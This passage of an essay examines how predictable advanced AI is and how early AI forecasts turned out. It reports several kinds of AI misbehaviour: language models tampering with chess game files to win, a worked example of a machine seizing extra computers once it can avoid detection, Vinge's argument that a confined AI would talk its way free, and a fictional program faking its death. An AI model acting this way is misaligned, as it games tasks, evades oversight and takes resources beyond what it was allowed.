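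Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the theorem but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They suggest building machines from parts already proved safe, and joining them only in ways that preserve the proof. They also describe a filter for a machine that always produces its output within a fixed number of steps. A second program, the judge, examines each output, and if it rejects one, the system substitutes a harmless output that the judge is known to accept. This guarantees that everything the system emits will satisfy the judge, even if nobody understands how the machine works.

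The guarantee is still only as reliable as the judge, so the purpose gap remains. Melo and colleagues also note that the guarantee may fail when a machine acts repeatedly, because approving each output separately is different from approving the whole sequence. A judge that looked at one order at a time might have approved all four million trades that caused Knight Capital's losses that morning.

The halting theorem applies only to machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with a fixed memory, left to itself, must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, so in principle someone can always find out which. Most of the practical difficulty remains, however, because a memory of only 300 bits already has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues add that checking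 one computer this way takes a much bigger one, which would itself need checking.

### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, that nobody can predict this growth by rational or scientific methods, and that nobody can therefore predict the course of history. Kanitscheider (1999), in *Humans and Future Communication Systems*, summarizes why the growth of knowledge is unpredictable: if anyone knew tomorrow's discovery today, it would be today's discovery.

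If machines make most discoveries, the difficulty of predicting a discovery applies directly to what they do. People could predict in detail what a machine will do with a new kind of engine it invents only by inventing the engine first. Yampolskiy's proof is similar, since in both cases a sufficiently exact prediction would give the predictor the thing being predicted.

Less exact predictions do not have this effect. Medical researchers can reasonably expect someone to develop a vaccine for a disease, and estimate how many lives it will save, without knowing what will be in it. Kanitscheider mentions a second reason, that new ideas arise partly by chance in the brain. Chance is less of an obstacle with a computer, because engineers can record any random numbers it uses and run it again with the same ones.

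People can also rule some things out. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought it ridiculous to claim that nobody can usefully predict anything about a world with dominant machines, since the laws of physics exclude many possibilities. For example, Arbital says that even an arbitrarily clever machine should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Such exclusions are only as reliable as the science behind them. Arbital also suggests that the people of the tenth century could not have contained those of the twentieth, and that we should not assume we are the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

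Ruling out outcomes is reliable in chemistry, where the rules are well understood, but of little use in human psychology, where people keep discovering new ways to influence one another. For example, physics can justify trusting a locked steel door to hold, but it can't rule out someone persuading the guard to open it.

Popper's argument applies to human scientists too, and people have lived with unpredictable discoveries for centuries. Machines would worsen the problem mainly by making discoveries faster, which would leave people less time to react to each one. Wiener's concern was also about timing.

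### How people respond to what they are given

Von Neumann's remark about first guesses concerned the effects of technology on society, and sociologists had already studied why such guesses fail. Robert Merton, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), gave several reasons. People may not know enough, or may wrongly assume that what worked before will work again. They may want an immediate result so much that they ignore other consequences, or hold values that keep them from considering consequences at all.

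Merton added that a prediction about society can change what it predicts. His example was Marx's forecast that wealth would become concentrated while the masses grew more miserable. Socialists spread the forecast, workers organized, and their organizations slowed the developments that Marx had predicted. An astronomer's prediction has no such effect on a planet's orbit, but warnings about machines can affect what people do with them. If Wiener's readers had all installed good controls, the disasters he warned about would not have happened, and critics would have called him an alarmist.

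David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so much a part of their economy and habits that changing it is slow and expensive. He mentioned a British royal commission from the early days of the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was the dust cars raised from untarred roads.

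This is the best supported of the four arguments because there are so many examples of it. It also depends the least on intelligence. The commission failed to predict traffic jams and suburbs, even though cars are not intelligent. The argument therefore doesn't support Vinge's belief that superhuman intelligence brings a new kind of unpredictability.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies that people can still correct after they discover a mistake. Von Neumann gave similar advice. *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* reproduces a passage in which he saw no safeguard except a long sequence of "small, correct decisions", made day by day or year by year. Both men assumed that people would have the time and power to make the next decision. If Vinge was right that progress would become a runaway, people would not get to make a long sequence of decisions.

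### Predicting who will win

The main reply to this pessimism is that people can often predict outcomes even when they cannot predict the actions that lead to them. Yampolskiy quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, on this "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". The makers of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, knew it would play to win without knowing which moves it would make.

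Chess ratings make this exact. In the Elo system, the expected score *E* of a player whose rating is *d* points above the opponent's is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half. With a 400-point advantage, the power of ten is 10⁻¹, or 0.1, so *E* is 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

| Rating advantage | Expected score per game | Expected points from 110 games |
|---|---|---|
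| 0 | 0.50 | 55 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 84 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 100 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 109 |

Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can use this table, which contains no information about any move. A beginner will usually find a very strong player's moves harder to guess than a weak player's, but the stronger the player, the more confident the beginner can be about the result.

Vinge himself made a prediction of this kind. He argued that people could not keep a superhuman machine confined, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. A week for the masters would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, who would surely find some "helpful advice" that led to freedom. Vinge's argument did not depend on what the advice would be, and he did not specify it.

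He was therefore less pessimistic in practice than his talk of discarding our models suggests. But the chess example makes prediction look easier than it would usually be, because it relies on a known goal, fixed rules and a record of past results.

Skill makes an outcome predictable only to someone who knows the skilled player's goal. Samuel's checkers program would have played to lose if someone had reversed a single sign. A chess player with a 400-point rating advantage has an expected score of about 0.91 when trying to win. If the player is equally likely to be trying to lose, and always loses when trying to, the expected score falls to about 0.45, and you can no longer tell from the advantage who is likely to win.

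Fixed rules limit how a machine can reach its goal, but in the experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues, some language models told to beat a chess program tampered with the game's files. A forecaster who predicted only that these models would try to win would have been right, but would not have foreseen the tampering. Similarly, the owner of Wiener's bottle factory could correctly predict an enormous number of bottles without predicting his own bankruptcy. A machine's goal usually determines only a small part of the outcome, and people also care about the rest.

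Ratings come from a long record of games against comparable opponents. Nobody has such a record for the first generally superior machine, and a game with everything at stake is a bad time to start one. According to *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, the Polish novelist suggested in the 1960s that people might use an intelligence amplifier as a "black box", without knowing its inner design in detail. That is reasonable when people can check each result before they act on it, as they can with a mathematical proof, but much riskier when the only way to check a plan is to carry it out.

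Yampolskiy also quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reply to Vinge. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and thought its advanced technology would let it make the world conform to its values. To predict what the world will look like, people might therefore only need to work out the values of the superintelligence's creators. This reverses Merton's argument, because the unpredictable responses of millions of people matter much less if one machine controls everything. But Bostrom's forecast requires the creators to pass on their values successfully, and Wiener doubted that anyone could do that by writing them down.

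### Sub-goals that most goals share

People might still predict what a machine will need even if they do not know its goal. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that machines with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and keep their goals from changing. Bostrom developed the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), arguing that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so we can infer little about a machine's goals from its intelligence alone. But he also thought some intermediate goals, such as staying in existence and obtaining resources, would help with so many final goals that most sufficiently intelligent machines would probably pursue them.

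Suppose one machine's goal is to prove theorems and another's is to make bottles. Both do better with more electricity, and neither can finish its work if someone switches it off. Good's machine that replaced its operators is an early example of a machine acting on such needs. Arbital extends the idea to an alien machine with an unknown purpose. If explorers found superconducting cables in it, they could guess that it carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for.

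This is an attempt to predict behavior without knowing the goal, so it would address the most serious weakness in the chess example. However, it faces several objections.

Some goals give a machine little reason to keep running. Melo and colleagues propose a penalty for running past a set time, larger than any reward the machine could earn. A machine that accurately pursued its original goal together with this penalty would aim to stop by then. This shows that not every machine would try to stay on, although this one could still seize resources or resist interruption before its time ran out.

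Whether a sub-goal is worth pursuing also depends on the risks. Suppose a machine has a 99 percent chance of completing its task with the computers it has. Taking over more computers would raise this to 99.5 percent, but there is a 2 percent chance that people would notice and switch it off. Its overall chance of success would be 0.98 × 0.995, or about 97.5 percent, so it does better to leave the other computers alone. If it is skilled enough to reduce the chance of being noticed to 0.1 percent, its overall chance rises to 99.4 percent, and taking the computers becomes worthwhile. The same machine with the same goal may therefore behave well for years and then stop doing so as its abilities or circumstances change. Yampolskiy's statement that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on these sub-goals does not account for such risks, and is stronger than Bostrom's.

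A more basic objection is that the argument applies only to machines that choose among plans to achieve a later result. A program that translates a sentence and then waits for the next one need not have a plan that a power cut would spoil. Engineers might build very capable machines of this kind. But people also want machines to carry out long tasks without supervision, and it is hard to see how a machine could do that well without considering what might stop it.

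The prediction is also vague about methods. lukeprog's timeline includes Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), in which a program that spreads between computers starts seeking survival and more resources, then fakes its death to grow in secret. A reader of Omohundro who had correctly predicted that the program would try to survive could still have concluded from its silence that it was gone.

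## How the early forecasts turned out

Most early writers did not say when machines would exceed people, but several gave dates, and nearly all of those dates have passed. Some forecasts were about what machines would be able to do, and others were about how machines would affect people's lives. The two kinds are best checked separately, because a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

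### Dates for what machines would do

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play his imitation game well enough to have at least a 30 percent chance of fooling an average interrogator after five minutes of questioning. He thought this would require storage for about a billion binary digits. He could program about a thousand digits a day, so sixty people working at that rate every day for fifty years would write just over a billion. He hoped that teaching the machine would be quicker.

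Turing was right about storage, since an ordinary home computer in 2000 had about a billion bits of memory, but nobody knew how to program one to pass as a person. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of 30 judges by pretending to be a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its bad English and ignorance. A 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, is much more convincing. People chatted for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time, then said which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to play a particular kind of character, 73 percent of the time. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 56 percent of the time. The version of Llama tested contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at 16 bits each take up about 6,500 times the storage in Turing's forecast.

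Turing's forecast was therefore about 25 years too early. In a 1952 BBC discussion, he said it would be at least 100 years, a period that ends in 2052, before a machine stood any chance in a harder test with no questions barred.

Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. In 2000, anyone who spoke that way could still expect disagreement. Turing had called it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think, but a poll would be a good way to test this second forecast, since it was about how people would speak.

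Simon and Newell made four bolder predictions for the next ten years, in a talk that Simon gave in 1957 and the two men published in 1958. A computer would be the world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them. According to Burck, Simon still stood by all four predictions in 1964, with three years left. All four failed, and Dreyfus used them effectively in his attack on the field.

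The chess prediction came true in 1997, thirty years late. It is harder to say when the mathematics prediction came true. In 1996 a program written at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, open for some sixty years, but a person had thought of the conjecture. Computers had already begun composing music in 1957 with the *Illiac Suite*, which Burck reported "tend[ed] to induce exasperation" on repeated hearings.

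In 1960 Wiener reported a more modest forecast from friends who worked on chess programs. They expected a program to play master chess in 10 to 25 years. He was not a chess expert, so he didn't endorse it. The forecast proved correct in 1983, when Belle, a machine built at Bell Laboratories, became the first to earn a master's rating from the United States Chess Federation. His friends had predicted the next stage of their own work and had given a wide range.

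Good revised his forecast several times, and Muehlhauser (2016) collected the successive versions. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until some time between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected the intelligence explosion in 1978, at a cost of between $50 million and $5 billion. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the century. In 1970 he put the date at about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than his 1962 estimate.

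| Forecast | Made in | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine fools three in ten interrogators for five minutes (Turing) | 1950 | About 2000 | 2025, or 2014 on a generous view |
| World chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 |
| Important new theorem (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 1967 | 1996 at the earliest |
| Music that critics admire (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 1967 | Not by 1967; no agreed date since |
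| Most psychological theories in the form of programs (Simon and Newell) | 1957 | 1967 | Has not happened |
| Master chess (Wiener's friends) | 1960 | 1970 to 1985 | 1983 |
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good) | 1965 | More likely than not by 2000 | Not by 2000, and no machine clearly meets his definition in 2026 |

Samuel, who did not expect machines to take over, was also too optimistic about their abilities. He told Burck that in twenty years or so, businessmen might talk to computers about their problems almost as they did to other employees. That would have been about 1984, but language models made such conversations ordinary nearly forty years later.

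Marvin Minsky's forecasts are harder to score. In 1961 he said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and he died in 2016 without seeing it. In 1964 he expected computers to be smarter than people "in many ways" within thirty years, which is too vague to check. The most notorious forecast attributed to him, that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, appeared in *Life* magazine in 1970. Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him, since the reporter also called Turing "Ronald" and wrote that a robot that could barely manage a straight corridor could explore the moon.

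Other experts were much more cautious. Good recalled that when Turing was writing, most scientists denied that intelligent machines were feasible. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in the early 1960s that the problem of machines taking over was "a long way in the future", if people ever had to face it. He did not expect spectacular results from artificial nerve nets within a decade or two. But he suspected that good pattern recognition and translation would need a kind of computer in which no single component had an easily described job. That description fits the networks that eventually succeeded fairly well.

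Shannon did not give a year for any of this, so he does not appear in tables of failed forecasts. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who doubted rapid progress may have had less reason to publish a prediction. If so, the famous forecasts make the experts of the time look more optimistic than they were.

### Michie's poll

A poll is less likely than a collection of famous quotations to leave out the doubters. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Donald Michie (1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Michie headed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh and had been a close friend of Good's at Bletchley Park. He published a graph and a few sentences of description, and Muehlhauser gives the percentages from another 1973 paper.

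| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will computers show intelligence at an adult human level? | Within 20 years: 27%. In 20 to 50 years: 32%. In more than 50 years: 42% |
| What will success do to human intellectual and cultural life? | Most said it would enhance it rather than cause it to atrophy |
| How great is the risk that intelligent machines will ultimately take over human affairs? | About half said "negligible", most of the rest "substantial", and a few "overwhelming" |

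AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that the paper gives little detail about its method, and that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll himself. He probably did, since Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, found in the archives that he had given the same questionnaire to a small conference in June 1972, on the first day and again on the last. AI Impacts also says that almost all respondents expected to wait more than twenty years, but 27 percent expected to wait twenty years or less.

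The people who chose twenty years were wrong by 1992. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three-quarters of the answers could at that point still turn out to be right, which is surprising for a field with such a reputation for hype. The fifty-year limit passed in 2022, shortly before language models became famous, when few people would have said that any computer matched an adult in all areas. The largest group, 42 percent, expected to wait more than fifty years. Their forecast has already come true if present machines meet that standard, and otherwise remains open.

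The question about a takeover is harder to interpret because Michie did not report how many people answered it, and it had no date and no definition of a takeover. It also had no option between "negligible" and "substantial", so someone who put the risk at 5 percent could reasonably have chosen either. Still, roughly half of those who answered did not call the risk negligible, at a time when Michie listed a robot that could assemble a car's water pump among the field's achievements. Wiener and Good were evidently not alone in their concern about machines taking control.

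### The automation scare

The public worried more about jobs. In 1950 Wiener had warned in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that automatic machines would be the economic equivalent of slave labor, and that anyone competing with them would have to accept a slave's conditions. He wrote that the resulting unemployment would make the depression of the 1930s "seem a pleasant joke". He thought the machines would take ten or twenty years to become established.

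In March 1964 a group of activists, economists and scientists, among them the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. Two of its revolutions were in weapons and in human rights. The third was "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, and the argument about it goes like this:

1. Cybernation makes almost unlimited production possible with less and less human labor.
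2. Most people get their income, and so their ability to buy things, from a job.
3. As machines take over the jobs, people will therefore be unable to buy what the machines can produce.
4. So the government should guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

Burck dismissed this view, calling the group offbeat and noisy. He expected the computer to be remembered as the invention that kept the American economy growing. In his article, he was a journalist reporting what researchers had told him and written, but on employment he mostly gave his own opinion.

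Congress set up a national commission on automation the same year, and it reported in 1966. The commissioners concluded that technology eliminates jobs but not work. They blamed the unemployment of the early 1960s mainly on demand that had grown too slowly. If output per worker rises by 3 percent a year and the number of people who want jobs rises by 1.5 percent, people must buy about 4.5 percent more each year to keep everyone employed. If they buy only 3 percent more, unemployment will rise, and it will look as if the machines are to blame. The commissioners still thought displaced workers would need help, and they recommended public jobs for people who could find no others and a minimum income for families. They therefore disagreed with the memorandum about the cause of unemployment but supported much of what it had proposed.

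The commission's forecast proved more accurate. American unemployment fell from about 5 percent in 1964 to 3.5 percent in 1969, and by 2000 the number of people with jobs had roughly doubled. These figures are imperfect evidence, because a large tax cut and the Vietnam War also raised demand in the late 1960s. But if machines had been removing the need for labor nearly as fast as the memorandum described, neither could have kept unemployment low for more than a few years.

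Both sides also wrongly expected computers to raise productivity quickly, though they disagreed about who would benefit. From about 1973 until the mid-1990s, American productivity grew only about half as fast as it had in the decades after the Second World War, even as companies bought enormous numbers of computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

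The memorandum's first premise was wrong about the machines of 1964, which could not do most jobs. The commission's answer doesn't show what would happen if machines could do nearly all of them. Simon had considered that possibility in 1960, when he predicted that within twenty years machines would be technically capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate this forecast, because Simon added that humans would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as those involving rough terrain or dealing with people face to face.

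That addition softens the forecast less than Muehlhauser suggests, because workers can have a comparative advantage without being better than machines at anything. Suppose that a machine can sort 100 letters or wrap 20 parcels in an hour, while a person can sort 5 letters or wrap 10 parcels. Although the machine is better at both, an hour of wrapping by the person frees half an hour of the machine's time, in which it can sort another 50 letters. It therefore still makes sense to employ the person, though perhaps not for much pay. If the machine costs $2 an hour to run, half an hour of its time is worth $1, and no employer will pay more than that for an hour of wrapping. Simon was right that people could have work in a world of superior machines, and Wiener was right to ask what the work would pay. Neither point had been tested by 1980, because Simon's forecast about the machines failed.

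### Consequences nobody could count

Michie's conference had met at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como, to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence. Its starting point was a 1971 paper by the psychologist Richard Gregory, who had helped found the Edinburgh department. Gregory thought the history of engineering showed that important effects arise from "completely unnoticed origins". According to Powell, his example was the horse-drawn bus. It led people to build poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the damp made the residents ill.

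Gregory did not try to forecast an equivalent for computers. He thought the effects would depend on what kind of intelligence machines turned out to have, and would be less harmful if it were quite unlike our own. He also discussed a machine that acted as a judge, and argued that adding up outcomes could not settle whether to use one, because the question was moral. Courts have since used algorithms to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. People still argue about the accuracy of these estimates, but also about the moral question of whether a court should treat anyone this way, however accurate the estimate is.

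The ten men who met at the villa, nearly all of them computer researchers, drew up a list of risks. They feared that people would lose freedom by handing decisions to machines, and lose control of systems too complex to understand. They thought machine intelligence might help political megalomaniacs, or give democracies new means of detection, persuasion and coercion. They also expected cut-throat international competition to build it. Michie described city dwellers whose power, traffic, banking and hospitals depended on networks that nobody fully understood any longer. As remedies, he suggested audits of computer programs, and programs to analyze other programs.

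Powell calls these predictions significantly accurate. They do seem accurate today, but a list of risks without dates or quantities can hardly turn out false, and competition between countries was easy to predict in 1972. The group's prediction of a loss of understanding is more impressive, because they expected intelligence to come from programs that people wrote. Powell observes that the harms came through neural networks, a method the group had not considered.

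After making the list, the group did almost nothing about it. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought it was too early to speculate and expected intelligent machines to help people choose better policies when the time came. The group signed a statement that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. Powell attributes this partly to faith in the research and partly to fear for its funding, because a critical government report on the field was already on its way in Britain. Michie tried and failed three times to organize another meeting.

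### Samuel's verdict on Wiener

In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) commented on a 1952 paper by his old opponent Wiener. Samuel wrote that Wiener had been complacent in 1952, because he thought computers would always be severely limited. According to Samuel, Wiener later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and died too soon to see that his fears were largely unjustified.

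The first claim is partly right. Wiener had thought that computers were too bulky to compete with the brain at storing and processing information, which became their main use. He had also expected automatic factories, but Samuel noted that these were still not fully realized.

But Wiener had warned of the cruelty of automatic factories in 1949 and of mass unemployment in 1950, before he wrote the paper that Samuel was discussing. The sentence Samuel quotes, in which Wiener says that the age of the machine may be one of great human prosperity, begins "If we accept the primacy of man over his means of production", and Wiener doubted that employers would accept this. Samuel seems to have read this conditional statement as a prediction, and so concluded that Wiener had changed his mind, which the earlier writings don't support.

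His second claim is better supported for unemployment than for war. By 1981, the ten or twenty years Wiener had given for mass unemployment were long over, and it had not come. But Wiener's worst fear was of a learning machine that decided when to launch nuclear weapons, and no government was known to have built one. The absence of a disaster doesn't show that this warning was unjustified, because governments may have heeded it.

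Incidents from shortly before Samuel wrote also provide some evidence. In November 1979, someone at the American air defense headquarters loaded data from an exercise into the live warning system, and the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced more false alarms. Officers checked the radars and satellites directly, found nothing, and stood down. The computers had been what Wiener in 1952 called a material embodiment of human shortcomings, and people prevented a disaster by staying involved, as he had advised in the 1960s. The incidents also support Samuel, because people discovered the errors in time.

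### What studies of past forecasts have found

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction, regardless of the decade. Experts and non-experts made similar predictions, and current predictions resembled those that had already failed. In a related paper, Armstrong explains that this matters even to people who have no interest in dates, because the claim that AI would be dangerous is itself a prediction, and anyone who takes it seriously needs to know how reliable predictions in this field are.

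Muehlhauser warns against reading too much into the collection. He examined a later version with 65 forecasts, 46 of which came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists who met in the 1990s, and people one enthusiast interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A pattern in their answers may reflect only what people in those circles told one another.

From reading the histories, he concludes that hype about human-level machines peaked between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about programs for narrow commercial purposes. He guesses that 15 hours of talking to optimists in the 1960s might have won him over, but that 40 hours of study would have brought him closer to Shannon's view, especially if he had read Dreyfus. He admits that he can't really know this, because he already knew what happened next when he read Dreyfus.

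Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, was more pessimistic about learning from old forecasts in general. Forecasters often worded their predictions too loosely for anyone to score, as Minsky did with "in many ways". They also rarely said how confident they were, which makes it impossible to tell a bad forecaster from an unlucky one.

More recently, experts have instead underestimated progress. The blog Planned Obsolescence found that language models' improvement in 2022 and 2023 surprised most of them. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...*, reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. Adding a few decades to each expert forecast to correct for the errors of the 1960s would have made these forecasts even less accurate.

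The experts predicted some advances too late and others too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the dates they gave for particular tasks with what happened. They expected programs to be able to write simple sorting algorithms in 2026, but this happened in 2021. They also expected machines to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as people by about 2021, but neither had happened when the article appeared.

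Michie had explained part of this in 1973. People can tell that grandmaster chess is difficult because most of them are bad at it. But everyone is an expert at moving about and handling objects, having practiced since infancy and forgotten the practice, so these tasks seem easy until someone tries to program them. He pointed out that a computer had already guided astronauts to the moon and back, but that sending a machine to the tobacconist and back would be much harder, because a few equations described everything that mattered on the moon trip. Forecasters who judge a task by how clever a person needs to be to do it will therefore get the order in which machines master tasks wrong, whether or not they are optimists.

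### What a failed date shows

A failed forecast shows that at least one of the assumptions behind its date was false, but not which one. Good's date depended on how soon he thought engineers could match a lizard's intelligence and then a baby's. His argument for an intelligence explosion did not depend on when the machines arrived, so it remained untested when the year 2000 passed without them.

A missed date should still lower confidence a little that the machine will ever come. Suppose someone in 1965 was 90 percent sure that people would eventually build an ultraintelligent machine, and thought that if they did, there was a 60 percent chance it would be by 2000. This person gave a 54 percent chance (0.9 × 0.6) that it would come by 2000, in line with Good's "more probable than not", a 36 percent chance (0.9 × 0.4) that it would come later, and a 10 percent chance that it would never come.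 Once 2000 has passed without the machine, only the last two possibilities remain, and confidence that it will come should fall to 36/46, or about 78 percent. Someone equally sure that the machine would be built, but who gave only a 10 percent chance that it would be by 2000 if it was built at all, should fall from 90 percent to 81/91, or about 89 percent. The missed date should therefore mainly affect people who were confident about the date.

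A forecast can also come true even though the reasoning behind it was wrong. Many early researchers wanted to build a chess champion because they believed that anyone who succeeded would have found the core of human thought. Deep Blue eventually beat Kasparov, but it could only play chess.

Wiener's argument about speed and purpose had no date, so it could neither fail in this way nor earn a good record. It has to be tested on cases where people ran fast machines with badly specified goals, by checking whether they found out in time. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 were caught in time, which supports Samuel, but Knight Capital found its problem too late, which supports Wiener.
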